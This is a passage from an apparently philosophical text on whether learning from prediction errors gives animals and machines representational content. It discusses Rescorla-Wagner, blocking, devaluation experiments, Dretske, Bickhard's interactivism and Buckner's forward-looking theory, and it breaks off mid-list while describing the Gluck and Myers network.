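### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Psychologists found evidence that predictability does matter. In *A Theory of Pavlovian Conditioning* (1972), Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for experiments in which a cue comes before some event, such as a shock, whatever the animal does:

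ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the cue's associative strength, a measure of how strongly the cue is linked to the event, and ΔV is the change in V on one trial. α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β on how quickly the event produces learning. λ is the greatest associative strength the event can support, and it is zero when the event doesn't occur. ΣV is the combined associative strength of all the cues present. The term in brackets is therefore the prediction error, the difference between what the animal received and what the cues together predicted.

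Suppose a noise comes before a shock, αβ is 0.3 and λ is 100.

| Trial | Strength before | Prediction error | Change | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 21 | 51 |
| 3 | 51 | 49 | 14.7 | 65.7 |
| 4 | 65.7 | 34.3 | 10.3 | 76 |
| 5 | 76 | 24 | 7.2 | 83.2 |

The shock is the same every time, but the rat learns less from each one than from the one before. After 16 trials the strength is 99.7. If the shocks then stop, λ falls to zero, the error becomes negative, and the noise's strength drops by about 30 points on the next trial.

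Suppose that after those 16 trials the experimenter adds a light, presented together with the noise before each shock. The noise already predicts the shock almost perfectly, which leaves an error of only 0.3. Over eight such trials the light gains less than 0.2. Without the earlier noise trials, the light and the noise would both have started at zero, and the light would have reached almost 50. Psychologists call this effect blocking.

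Leon Kamin had already reported it in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1969). His rats were pressing a lever for food when a cue came on for three minutes and ended with a shock. Frightened rats press less, so he measured their fear by dividing the presses during the cue by the total during the cue and the three minutes before it. A score of 0.5 means the cue had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing during the cue. He then tested each group with the light alone.

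| Training | Score for the light |
|---|---|
| Light and noise together, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Noise alone, 16 trials, then light and noise together, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| Light and noise together, 8 trials, then noise alone, 16 trials | 0.25 |
| Noise alone, 24 trials | 0.44 |

The rats in the second row had received eight shocks after the light, yet feared it no more than rats that had never been shocked after it. When Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes on the trials with both cues, the rats did learn to fear the light. But the blocking effect is less dependable than textbooks suggest. *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect* (Maes and colleagues, 2016) reported 15 failures to reproduce it in rats and mice.

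Where blocking occurs, it challenges the idea that each pairing simply strengthens a connection. It also complicates Dretske's account, because the light preceded the shock just as reliably in the second group as in the first. An explanation of why a state gains control must therefore include both what the state indicates and what the animal's other states already predicted.

But blocking doesn't show that a rat expects a shock in particular. V measures how strongly a cue predicts something, not what it predicts, and two quite different events with the same λ and β would produce the same series of numbers. A creature could follow the rule with one adjustable number for each cue, which is hardly more than the thermostat that learns when to start the boiler. Lockery and Stich include blocking among the kinds of learning that *Aplysia* or its close relatives can manage. (Computer scientists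 later extended the rule from whole trials to successive moments, as temporal-difference learning.)

### Lettuce in place of banana

An older experiment tested whether animals anticipate a particular food. In *An Experimental Study of Representative Factors in Monkeys* (1928), O. L. Tinklepaugh let a monkey watch him put food under one of two cups, then hid the cups behind a screen for a while before letting the monkey choose. When the food was lettuce, the monkey usually found and ate it. On some trials, he hid a piece of banana and secretly replaced it with lettuce behind the screen.

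A monkey called Psyche ran to the correct cup, picked it up and reached out, but stopped before touching the lettuce. She looked under and around the cup, then walked away without eating. Sometimes she shrieked at the people watching. The lettuce was the same in both kinds of trial, so her reaction must have depended on what she had seen the experimenter hide. A strengthened response cannot explain the difference, because she made the correct choice and found a food she normally accepted.

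But monkeys like banana more than lettuce, so Psyche may have expected only something better than lettuce, not banana in particular. Disappointment at getting a worse food might well explain her anger and her refusal to eat. It explains her search less well, since looking under the cup makes sense if she expected something that might still be there. But this evidence consists largely of descriptions of individual monkeys, and swapping foods that a monkey liked equally would have been a better test.

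Psyche's search also isn't learning. She formed her expectation by watching once and reacted within seconds when it proved wrong. Her search doesn't show whether she changed any expectation for later trials. An animal might therefore show that it expected something definite without completing the last step of the learning criterion.

### Food that a rat no longer wants

Outcome devaluation avoids some of these difficulties. An experimenter trains an animal to act for a food, makes the food unattractive, and then checks whether the animal still performs the action. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla used this method in *Postconditioning Devaluation of a Reinforcer Affects Instrumental Responding* (1985). Their rats learned two responses, each for a different reward, such as pressing a lever for pellets and pulling a chain for sugar water. With the lever and chain out of reach, the experimenters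 then let the rats consume one of the rewards and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several pairings of the reward with illness, the rats avoided it.

In the test, the rats could press and pull again, but neither response produced food. They made fewer of the responses that had earned the reward they now avoided. For example, a rat that had learned to avoid pellets pressed less but kept pulling. Reward had strengthened both responses in the same way, so strengthening alone cannot explain the difference. The rats could not have learned it during the test either, since no pellets appeared. They must have stored which response brought which reward.

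More training can remove this sensitivity. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Christopher Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded lever presses and others 500, then made the food unattractive to half of each group. The aversion reduced pressing in the rats trained with 100 presses but made no reliable difference in those trained with 500. Psychologists call pressing that is insensitive in this way a habit. The rat may still have an expectation about pellets, but the expectation no longer guides its pressing, and the learning criterion requires that it does.

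Dretske's simple model fits the habit better, because it contains only a connection from C to M. The rat with 100 presses also has a stored link between pressing and pellets. Yet his theory counts C as a proto-belief in both rats, so it seems to treat a connection as a belief even though that connection cannot include an expected outcome.

### Heyes and Dickinson's criteria

Philosophers and psychologists often distinguish these two kinds of behaviour. In the standard version, which Butterfill describes in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, associations can explain a mere response, while a purposive action needs an explanation that makes it rational. It is less clear how an experimenter could tell them apart. Dennett and the ethologist Donald Griffin both accepted that some animal behaviour doesn't call for a description in terms of beliefs and goals, but Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches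 to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, argues that neither gave adequate guidance on how to identify it. Griffin, for instance, thought it suggestive of intentional action that a caddis fly larva will cut new pieces of leaf to repair its damaged case.

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed criteria in a 1990 paper and defended them in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They hold that an animal's action warrants an intentional explanation only if experiments show that it depends on two states working together:

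- a desire for an outcome, so that the animal should act differently when the outcome loses or gains value for it
- a belief that the action causes the outcome, so that the animal should act differently when the action stops causing the outcome or begins to prevent it.

Devaluation tests for the desire, but rats can fail such a test for a reason unrelated to whether they have desires. Dickinson and Dawson found that changing rats from hungry to thirsty affected what they did to get sugar solution, but only if the rats had earlier consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't give the rats that experience might wrongly conclude that their behaviour wasn't intentional. Heyes and Dickinson therefore don't treat any single failure as decisive.

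One test of the belief is an omission schedule, in which the animal gets food only if it refrains from a certain response. Wayne Hershberger arranged a food bowl so that it retreated from chicks twice as fast as they approached. They could reach it only by walking away from it, but they kept running towards it. Heyes and Dickinson concluded in 1990 that a chick's approach to food fails the belief test, while a rat's lever pressing can pass both tests.

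Colin Allen and the ethologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks still obtained food about 30 per cent of the time, which might be enough to maintain a belief that approaching brings food. Heyes and Dickinson replied with a record of a pigeon's pecking. A small visual signal had always come before food, so the pigeon pecked at it. The experimenters then withheld food on every trial on which the pigeon pecked, and its pecking died away. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If occasional success had been maintaining a belief that pecking brings food, food earned by pecking should have revived the pecking. Instead, food that the pigeon got by not pecking revived it.

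This pigeon raises a difficulty for the learning criterion. It links the signal with food, and the link weakens when food fails to come and recovers when food comes. The link influences its behaviour, and the changes last from trial to trial. The pigeon therefore seems to complete all four steps, yet we can credit it only with expecting food after the signal, not with expecting pecking to bring food. Beisecker's imaginary beetle differs because it chooses an act for the outcome it has stored with that act. So "acts on its expectations" covers both a link that merely triggers a movement and a link that gives the animal a reason to make it.

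Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, discuss a similar limit in the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. Plovers can learn that a particular person who comes near the nest is harmless. But when a plover near its nest identifies something approaching on foot as a predator, its only response is the broken-wing display. Learning has changed what triggers this fixed routine. Starzak and Newen hold that a state is more like a belief the less it is tied to one response and the more it can combine with other information and different wants. By this standard, the state of the rat that can press or pull, depending on which food it wants, is more like a belief than the plover's.

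Allen and Bekoff also suggested that an intentional state might affect behaviour without reasoning from means to ends. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could then distinguish it from a state with no content. Evolution makes much unthinking behaviour look sensible in an animal's usual surroundings, so they recommend testing animals where the usual connections no longer hold. Their argument about evidence is strong, but it doesn't show that an animal that fails the test has no contentful states.

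### What is the rat's state about?

These experiments help show whether an animal anticipates an outcome, but not what C represents. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, describes a version of the Skinner box in which the experimenter closes switch A. This lights the lamp and closes switch B, which connects the lever to the feeder. After training, C indicates that the lamp is on. It also indicates that the city's power grid is working, that the experimenter is in the lab, that both switches are closed, that pressing will bring a piece of Rat Chow, and that pressing will bring food. Stich is willing to exclude the power grid, but he does not see how the idea of a function selects one of the conditions closer to the rat.

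In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) defined information strictly. A signal carries the information that something is F only if the probability that it is F is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and less than 1 given that knowledge alone. He argued that any lower threshold would be arbitrary. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, somebody who draws one without looking doesn't know that it is red.

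Buckner thinks this strictness gives Dretske a strong answer to the problem of indeterminacy, but Stich's example suggests otherwise. If the wiring never fails, every condition on Stich's list has a probability of 1. Dretske does require a lawful dependence, which would exclude a radio that happened to be playing whenever the lamp was on, but not anything the wiring guarantees.

Suppose the equipment is less reliable. During training, C occurs 100 times. The lamp is on for 90 of these, and sunlight on the same wall triggers C the other 10 times. The feeder works only when the lamp is on, and it jams on 9 of those 90 occasions.

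| Possible content of C | Occasions on which it was true | Errors during training |
|---|---|---|
| There is a bright patch on the wall | 100 | 0 |
| The lamp is on | 90 | 10 |
| Pressing will bring food | 81 | 19 |

If indication must be perfect, C indicates only the bright patch. The rat then could not have made an error during training, as Buckner's dilemma implies.

If indication requires a probability of only, say, 0.9, the 10 responses to sunlight can count as errors about the lamp. But the training record doesn't require this reading, and a bright patch fits the record better. If we prefer the condition most closely tied to reward, the third reading looks best, and then the jams are errors too. The disjunction problem therefore returns. The lower threshold also breaks a principle that Dretske wanted to keep, that information survives perfect copying from one signal to the next. C indicates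 the lamp with probability 0.9, and the lamp indicates food with probability 0.9, but C indicates food with probability only 0.81, which is below the threshold.

Lockery and Stich consider the suggestion that C represents whatever was present when reward came. If the feeder rewards only some presses, C would represent only the lamp flashes during which a press was rewarded. But the rat cannot tell those flashes from the others, and it presses during both. If C instead represents everything that triggers it, the rat is never wrong.

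Stich gives an example in which it is unclear even what a bird's internal state indicates. Birds that eat poisonous monarch butterflies learn to avoid them, and they also avoid viceroys, which look similar but, in his example, are harmless. One species of these birds lives across a whole region, with many viceroys at one end and none at the other. The bird's internal state indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, and monarchs or viceroys where there are many. Stich sees no principled way to decide where between the two ends the change occurs. A bird in the middle that avoids a rare viceroy may be making a mistake or correctly identifying a monarch-or-viceroy.

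### The best reply open to Dretske

Dretske does not have to remove all vagueness. Manfredi and Summerfield (1998) distinguish a fairly minor "looseness of fit" between a state and its content from the major problem of explaining how a state can be about something that isn't there. Stich's uncertain middle region might be only a case of looseness, but the question of whether the rat is ever wrong about the lamp belongs to the major problem.

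Dretske answers that C represents the condition whose indication explains why C came to cause M. We can test this by changing the box. If the lamp and feeder ran on a battery, the rat would learn just as well, so C's connection with the power grid doesn't matter. If the lamp were no longer correlated with a working feeder, the rat would not learn to press in response to it. This test eliminates many of Stich's candidates, but it leaves both the lamp and the food, because C is correlated with food only through the lamp.

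Dretske would have a stronger case with a rat that has learned several signals. In *Misrepresentation* (1986), he considered creatures that can detect the same condition in more than one way and can learn new ways of detecting it. Suppose a rat learns that a lamp, a tone and a draught of air each mean that the lever will work, and that all three come to produce a single state, D, which controls its pressing. The signals have nothing obvious in common except the working lever, which suggests that D represents that the lever will work. A rule that Bennett proposes in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* supports the same reading. He would not explain behaviour by a belief that P if some simpler description, not involving P, picks out the circumstances in which the behaviour occurs. "Bright patch" is a simpler description for a rat that has learned only the lamp, but no single sensory description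 covers all three signals.

On this reading, D is false whenever the tone sounds and the lever does nothing, even during training. A critic could still claim that D means "lamp or tone or draught". Dretske would reply that this list is never complete, since the rat could learn a fourth signal tomorrow. This is a good reply, but it relies on what the rat could learn next, and his theory was supposed to derive content from what had already happened. Buckner goes further and holds that future error correction determines the content.

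The reply also works only for animals that have a state like D. For a rat that knows only one lamp, it may be best to accept that C has no content more definite than a bright patch. Devaluation can partly settle what outcome the rat expects. If a rat that became ill after eating Rat Chow stops pressing for chow but still pulls for sugar water, it expected something more specific than food when it pressed. But rats learn such aversions largely through flavour, so the test leaves open whether the rat expected a kind of food or only a taste.

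## A robot that detects its own failures

Dretske used the past to judge whether a rat's state is correct or mistaken. In *Interaction and Representation*, Mark Bickhard, a philosopher at Lehigh University, looks instead at what happens when a system acts. He holds that a system represents its surroundings by keeping track of what it could do there, and that it can find out it was wrong by trying something and failing. He calls this theory interactivism and means it to cover machines as well as animals.

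### Trying a door

A frog can flick its tongue at a fly, but if the shadow of a hawk passes over, it would do better to jump into the water. Bickhard infers that such an animal must be able to indicate that an interaction is possible without starting it. It must also indicate how each interaction would turn out, or it would have no basis for choosing. The following robot, which fetches mugs from an office kitchen, is an invented example that fits his outline.

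1. The robot comes to a door, and the pattern in its camera puts it into an internal state, K.
2. K activates two pointers, which work like addresses in a computer program. One leads to a routine for pushing, the other to a routine for taking the long way round. With each routine the robot stores a pointer to the internal state in which that routine should end. For pushing, this is state E, which comes on when the pressure on the bumper drops while the wheels are still turning.
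3. The robot selects pushing, because E leads on to the kitchen by the shorter route.
4. Somebody has locked the door. After five seconds the robot is still not in E. It takes the long way round, and it deletes the pointer from K to pushing.

The theory can explain representation only if the outcome is an internal state. If the robot stored the outcome "the door opens", it would already have to represent the door, so the theory would assume the representation it is meant to explain. Storing a pointer to E doesn't require the robot to represent the door. Whether the robot enters E is a fact about the robot, so it can affect what the robot does next.

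Pushing leads to E only under certain conditions. For example, the door must be unlocked, the wheels must grip the floor, and nobody can be leaning on the other side. According to Bickhard, an indication that pushing will lead to E presupposes that the conditions hold, and this presupposition is true or false. The robot doesn't store a list of the conditions, which would be endless. Bickhard thinks truth and falsity first arise in this way, from parts that represent nothing.

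He also denies that K represents the door. K only sorts the places that produce it from the places that don't, which he calls contact. In his view, content comes from the indication of what the robot can do in the places that produce K. Similarly, the frog in his example represents an opportunity to flick its tongue and eat, rather than a fly.

This theory gives Bickhard a shorter way from mismatch to falsehood than Beisecker had. If an indication means only that pushing here will lead to E, then it is false if pushing doesn't lead to E. Bickhard claims that the disjunction problem disappears too, because it arises only for theories on which a state is about whatever it corresponds to. But he avoids the problem largely by settling for less definite contents. If swallowing a lead pellet puts the frog into the indicated state, the indication was true and the frog made no mistake. The beetle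 that squeezed a pod dabbed with saccharin made no mistake either. Bickhard accepts that an interactive representation doesn't pick out one thing uniquely, and he counts this as a strength.

Representations can have more definite content when indications connect with one another. A child can look at a toy block, turn it over, chew it or drop it, and each of these actions leaves the others available. They remain available if the child puts the block in a box and goes into the next room, but not if somebody burns it. Bickhard, borrowing from the psychologist Jean Piaget, proposes that to represent an object is to have a stable network of indications like this. A child who mistook a painted cube of sugar for a block would soon find some of these indications false.

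### Why the system itself has to find the error

Many theories of representation try to explain how a state can be false. Bickhard also requires that the system itself be able to detect the error, even if only occasionally and unreliably. He argues that something can be correct for a system only if it can also be incorrect for that system, and that an outside observer's judgment can't make it either one. Fodor had drawn a related contrast between frogs and people, who can recover from their mistakes.

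His other reason is learning. A system that cannot detect its failures cannot learn from them, so any improvement it shows must come from its design. Bickhard uses this point in *Interactivism* to test rival theories. Animals learn from error, so any theory that implies they cannot detect it must be false.

He thinks Dretske's theory fails this test. On that theory, the content of the rat's state C depends on how the rat learned, and the rat has no access to its own learning history. Even with that access, it would need to compare C's content with what is really in front of it, which would require another representation of the same thing. An old sceptical argument raises the same difficulty: nobody can step outside her own mind to check her beliefs against the world. Bickhard's robot avoids this difficulty because the indicated state and the state that actually occurs are both inside it.

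He seems right that learning from error requires detectable failure, which the coin machine lacked. But the argument against Dretske requires too much of the rat, which needs access to the failure but doesn't need access to whatever gives its state a content. A traveller whose watch is slow can discover this by missing her train, without knowing what makes it nine o'clock. Similarly, a rat that presses and gets no pellet has evidence that something was wrong, even if facts about its past determine what C means.

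A robot can also detect a failure without learning from it. It could register the failure, take the long way round and keep its pointer to pushing. Buckner adds the requirement that the system revise after a failure. For Bickhard, learning works by variation and selection. The world cannot impose a way of acting on a passive system, so the system has to construct one, try it and discard it if it fails.

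### A candle flame and a bacterium

Sometimes the fault lies in the robot. If its bumper jams, the door can swing open while E stays off, and the robot then deletes a good pointer. We can call this a false alarm only if the bumper was supposed to register the drop in pressure. Bickhard therefore needs a theory of what a part is supposed to do, and he doesn't want one that relies on natural selection or a designer.

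Bickhard finds it in physics. In *The Interactivist Model*, he distinguishes two ways in which things last. An atom stays as it is unless something hits it hard enough, and it can last for billions of years in isolation. A candle flame is far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state a physical process reaches when nothing flows in or out. If the flame is cut off from air and wax, it reaches equilibrium and goes out.

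A bath of chemicals can also stay far from equilibrium, but only because pumps keep supplying it from outside. The flame helps to maintain itself, because its heat keeps the temperature high enough for burning, melts and vaporises the wax, and sets up a current that brings in oxygen and removes waste. Bickhard calls such a process self-maintenant. The flame can't try anything else when the wax runs out, but a bacterium can change what it does to keep maintaining itself. It swims on while the sugar around it is getting more concentrated and tumbles when the concentration is falling. Bickhard calls such a system recursively self-maintenant.

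On Bickhard's account, a process serves a function for a system if it helps keep the system in existence. Pumping blood does this for an animal. The heart has the function of pumping because the other organs can do their work only if something in that position pumps. This account of function doesn't depend on the past, so a lion that came together by chance, like Swampman, would have a heart with a function. Ruth Millikan, a leading defender of teleosemantics, holds that its heart would have no function. Bickhard objects that her functions then make no causal difference, since this lion would be physically identical to one in the zoo. He adds that an organ must have been useful before selection could favour it, and he thinks this usefulness is itself a function.

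These norms extend to the environment. Swimming helps the bacterium survive only if there is sugar ahead, so swimming presupposes that there is. Bickhard regards even this as a minimal form of representation. He treats an action as true to its nature when it helps to maintain the system, and he says an anticipation is false when the interaction doesn't go as anticipated.

Those two standards can disagree, as they did when Beisecker's beetle got a meal from a red pod. When an empty pod was coated with saccharin, everything went as anticipated, but the beetle got no nourishment. So being useful isn't enough to make an indication true. A better reading is that the anticipated outcome determines what an indication means, while self-maintenance explains why missing that outcome is a failure and not just a change. But on this reading, the saccharin case still doesn't count as a mistake.

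### A robot with nothing at stake

The office robot learns which doors it can push, but nothing it learns about doors helps keep it in existence. Its owner plugs it in every night and replaces its worn parts. If she left it switched off in a cupboard for a year, she could start it again, which nobody could do with a flame.

This matters because Bickhard says his account of truth and content depends on a norm that comes from function in processes far from equilibrium. Taken strictly, this means the robot can form expectations, act on them and revise them when they fail, and still not be mistaken about anything. On this reading, the failure consists only of state E not coming on and the pointer disappearing. Learning from error would then not be enough for expectations with content, because the learner must also maintain itself.

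Self-maintenance isn't sufficient either. A candle flame maintains itself, but it has made no mistake when it is about to run out of wax, because it doesn't indicate or choose anything. Bickhard's full account requires both a self-maintaining system and indications that can fail.

Bickhard describes representation as a natural development in the evolution of agents, including artificial ones, so he does not exclude robots as such. A robot that kept its battery charged by learning which wall sockets worked would at least keep itself running, though its metal body would last without its help. Since Bickhard ranks self-maintaining systems in a hierarchy that begins with the flame, he could perhaps give this robot a low place.

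But suppose two robots have the same program and meet the same locked door. One finds its own sockets, and the other has an owner who plugs it in. Both fail to reach E and delete the pointer. It is odd to say that only the first was wrong about the door. A critic could adapt Bickhard's complaint about the two lions and object that where the electricity comes from makes no difference to what happens when the robots push the door. Bickhard can reply that the lions differ only in their past, while the robots differ in how they work now. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this difference should affect whether a robot can be wrong about the door.

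Bickhard's better argument for stakes concerns goals. The philosopher Robert Cummins described a toy car steered by a grooved card. A peg follows the groove and turns the front wheels, so a groove of the right shape takes the car through a maze. Cummins thought that the groove represents the maze. Bickhard points out that the same card is wrong if somebody wants the car to hit a certain wall, and nothing in the car determines which result counts as success. Likewise, not reaching E is a failure only if the robot was trying to reach it. The beetle's hunger served a similar purpose in the case of the comparing mechanism wired backwards.

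Self-maintenance would give a system a goal that nobody assigned, but it may not be the only way for a system to have a goal of its own. Although a programmer gave the office robot the goal of reaching the kitchen, that goal is now a state inside the robot and explains why the robot chooses one routine over another. If a standard can belong to a system no matter where it came from, perhaps a goal can too. Bickhard has shown that the learning criterion needs something to make a mismatch count as a failure, but he hasn't shown that this must be a stake in survival.

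### Four conditions on a map in a car

Cummins's car also appears in a theory that adopts much of Bickhard's. In *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, Gładziejewski (2015) asks when a part of a mechanism really works as a representation. He takes this challenge from the philosopher William Ramsey, who argued that many states cognitive scientists call representations only pass on causal influence, as a relay does. Gładziejewski answers with four conditions, using an ordinary map as his model.

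- *Structural resemblance.* The relations among the parts of the representation match relations among the parts of what it represents, and its usefulness depends on this match. The bends in the groove match the bends in the track.
- *Action guidance.* Another part of the mechanism uses the representation to do its job. The steering wheel follows the groove.
- *Decouplability.* The representation can guide action without being in causal contact with what it represents. In a weak form, this requires only that neither the groove nor the steering wheel touch the track. In a strong form, the whole system can use the representation when the track is absent, for example in planning.
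- *Error detection.* The mechanism can register that the representation is inaccurate.

The last two conditions exclude cases like a key, which has to resemble its lock to work, though nobody would say it represents the lock.

Gładziejewski imagines a car that meets the strong form of the third condition by carrying a miniature of itself. Before it drives, the car runs the miniature through a model track with one small card after another, and it copies the card that works best. He cites a robot described by Bongard, Zykov and Lipson in 2006 as a real mechanism somewhat like this.

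The car can then detect errors in one of two ways. Sensors along its sides can count how often it bounces off the edge of the track, and after a certain number of bounces the car stops and chooses another card. Or the car can record, during the trial with the miniature, what distances from the edges its sensors should report. On the real track it compares these predictions with the actual readings and stops when the difference gets too large. In both cases, a detector that reliably responds to the failure is enough, and the car does not have to represent the fact that its card is wrong.

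This car meets the learning criterion if it keeps the new card. It also has more than the criterion requires, since a learner could revise its expectations without storing anything whose structure matches the world's. For example, the thermostat that learns when to start the boiler stores a single number, which has no parts that could match parts of the world.

The thermostat may still represent something, because Gładziejewski claims only that his four conditions are jointly sufficient, not that each is necessary. He considers them sufficient because anything that meets them is similar enough to clear cases of representation, such as maps. His theory therefore doesn't settle whether learning is enough.

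He is less clear about whether a system must have something at stake in order to represent. In a note he follows Bickhard and explains success as a contribution to keeping the larger system far from equilibrium. But his main example is a car that succeeds by getting through a track, which does nothing to keep the car in existence. The note, taken literally, excludes this example, but if we accept the example, then a system can represent and misrepresent with nothing at stake.

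### Comparing two gauges

In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski agree with Bickhard that detecting errors is important, but deny that every detected mismatch is an error about the world. Their example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine, rise as it speeds up, and close the steam valve. The governor measures and corrects the engine's speed, but it cannot respond to inaccuracies in its own measurement.

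They contrast it with a controller that compares two or more independent indicators of speed. Suppose the engine should make 100 turns a minute, and the controller has one gauge driven by a belt and another that counts piston strokes. The belt slips, and the first gauge shows only 80 when the engine is making 100. A controller with only that gauge would open the valve until the gauge showed 100, with the engine actually making 125. The controller with two gauges detects that the two readings differ.

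This is coherence checking, the comparison of a system's own states with one another. Bielecka and Miłkowski had already made it central in their 2020 chapter, *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, which combines it with teleosemantics. In their account, mechanisms have the role of representing because of their biological function. When they also contain or interact with mechanisms that detect errors, the truth or accuracy of a representation can causally affect what the system does.

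Two gauges are better than one here because a belt and a piston have little in common except the speed of the engine. When the gauges disagree, at least one of them must be inaccurate. The beetle that checked its pods in three ways had the same advantage. But gauges can agree and both be wrong, for example if they share a slow clock, so coherence is only evidence of accuracy.

Coherence checking and learning can also occur separately. The controller can compare its gauges without ever changing an expectation, and the learning thermostat changes its lead time without comparing independent thermometers. Bielecka and Miłkowski allow that a control system may revise its model through simple feedback without being sensitive to what the model represents. They apply this to machine learning, saying that computing a difference between expected and actual values doesn't by itself make the stored data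 a representation. For them, completing the four steps of the learning criterion is therefore not enough for representation.

The distinction is less sharp than the governor example makes it seem. The office robot pushed because of its camera but registered the failure through its bumper, so one could describe the failure as a check that found two senses in disagreement. A defender of the learning criterion might therefore claim that a learner with several senses already checks for coherence whenever it acts. This claim is plausible for the robot, but it clearly fails for the thermostat.

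A robot has no biological function, so on a teleosemantic theory its functions would have to come from its designer or from its own learning. If they come from the designer, Dennett's challenge arises again. Bielecka and Miłkowski leave open which notion of function is right, while Bickhard's theory depends on his own notion being right.

### Alice at the bus stop

In the same paper, Bielecka and Miłkowski argue that any fallible but rational agent must have representations. In their example, a student named Alice goes to a bus stop that is just a pole with no timetable, because she remembers that a direct bus to the university comes at 9:05. The company cancelled the service the day before, so she waits for a bus that will not come.

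1. Alice is instrumentally rational, which means that she can choose suitable means to her goals.
2. If she is rational and represents her situation well enough, she chooses means that are likely to work.
3. This time she has chosen means that are not likely to work.
4. So either she isn't rational or she doesn't represent her situation well enough.
5. Since she is rational, she doesn't represent her situation well enough.

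The five steps are valid, but they show only that Alice doesn't represent her situation well enough. That is also true of a doorstop, which doesn't represent its situation at all. To conclude that Alice misrepresents her situation, we have to add that she represents it somehow. The story makes this very plausible, since her memory of the 9:05 bus explains why she is sitting there. But then this explanation, rather than the five steps, supports the claim that she has a false belief. The paper's other example, a dog that searches the garden for a bone its owner has taken away, depends on a similar explanation.

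A second argument extends the first to processes a person is unaware of. In some experiments, people adapt to masked signals, which another stimulus hides from awareness, and learn to hold back certain movements without knowing why. Bielecka and Miłkowski reason that if the mechanisms responsible are working properly and still select the wrong movement, they must be representing the situation inadequately. The missing step matters more here, because a learning thermostat that is working properly also makes a mistake when it starts the boiler too late on an unusually cold morning. By their own account, simple feedback of this kind need not involve any representation.

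They also hold that learning from mistakes requires representation. They use "learning from mistakes" to mean learning that is sensitive to whether a content is satisfied. This takes "wrong" to mean "false", which presupposes content. Their claim is reasonable, but it doesn't support the learning criterion, because it doesn't explain how a system that merely reduces its prediction errors could come to have contents.

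### Illusions that survive correction

Other philosophers deny that a system has to be able to detect its errors to represent something. *Error detection is not necessary for representation*, a paper in *Mind & Language*, argues that the error detection condition is unmotivated and too strong. Under this condition, a state represents something for a system only if the system can detect errors in its uses of that state. Scientists explain visual illusions by representations in the visual system, but theories committed to the condition cannot count these as representations.

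In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines have the same length, but the one with inward-pointing arrowheads looks longer than the one with outward-pointing arrowheads, even after the viewer has measured both. A natural explanation is that some state in her visual system represents the lines as unequal. If nothing in that system can register the mistake, the condition implies that the state represents nothing, and the explanation fails.

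A defender could answer that the viewer detects the error with her ruler, and that she is the system that matters. Bickhard requires only fallible, occasional detection. This answer works better for human beings than for an animal that has the same illusion and cannot measure anything. It also fits badly with explanations that assign the representation to the visual system itself. Bielecka and Miłkowski admit that nobody can normally stop seeing a stick in water as bent, and they contrast such illusions with the easily corrected misrepresentations in their own argument.

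The objection is most damaging to Bickhard, who says that a state can represent something for a system only if it can be in error for that system. Gładziejewski can accept the objection because he never claimed that error detection is necessary for representation. A defender of the learning criterion can accept it too, because the criterion states only a sufficient condition. If the objection succeeds, some states get their content from something other than detectable error. That would remove one reason for thinking that error detection gives a learner's states their content, but it would not provide an example of a learner whose expectations lack content.

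## A raven and a network that predicts its own input

For Bickhard, a robot is in error when its action doesn't turn out as indicated. The philosopher Cameron Buckner also starts from failures that a system can detect itself, but he asks what the system would learn to respond to by correcting them. Suppose a young dog barks at ducks on a pond and also at plastic decoys. Nothing in its past shows that it takes them all for ducks, rather than for things that are either ducks or decoys. But decoys never quack or fly off, and these surprises might gradually teach the dog to respond only to ducks. If so, on Buckner's theory, the state that makes it bark is already about ducks, and the dog is mistaken whenever a decoy triggers that state. He calls the theory forward-looking because what a state is about depends on how the animal would go on learning, not on how it learned in the past.

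### The definition and the four tiers

Buckner defines the content of a representation N, which is a pattern of activity in a brain or network. N currently indicates F, a configuration of features such as floating on water and having a certain outline. If properly functioning error-correction learning changes N in an environment E, N is systematically likely to become better at indicating a property F+. On this definition, F+ is the content of N in E.

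For the dog, F+ is being a duck. The dog may never reach the point where only ducks set off its state, since it might die tomorrow or never meet another decoy. Only the direction in which its errors would push N matters.

The definition covers only one of four tiers of content that Buckner distinguishes:

- Tier 1 content comes from natural selection and supports useful but inflexible behaviour.
- Tier 2 content comes from simple associative learning, as in Dretske's account of the rat and the lamp.
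- Tier 3 content comes from learning that corrects prediction errors, and the forward-looking definition applies here.
- Tier 4 content comes with language and social life, when people can discuss their successes and failures with one another.

A frog that snaps at pellets forever has no Tier 3 content. Buckner sums up his attitude to such animals as "fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents". But he doesn't have to say that the frog represents nothing, since its state may still have lower-tier content. He can also use the tiers to address illusions that survive correction, which are a problem for anyone who thinks all representation requires detectable error.

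### How the Gluck and Myers network learns

Buckner illustrates the theory with a model that Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers published in 1993. It represents the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, as a predictive autoencoder. *A deep network-based model of hippocampal memory functions* explains that an ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a smaller code and then reconstructs the input from that code. A predictive autoencoder uses the code to predict its next input instead.

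1. Signals from all the senses, which other parts of the brain have already processed, reach the network's input layer.
2. A hidden layer, with fewer units than the input layer, turns them into a compressed pattern of activity.
3. From this pattern, the output layer predicts the next state of the same stream of signals.
4. The next state arrives, and the network measures how far the prediction was from it.
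5. Backpropagation, a method that works backwards from the output, calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts it to make similar errors less likely.

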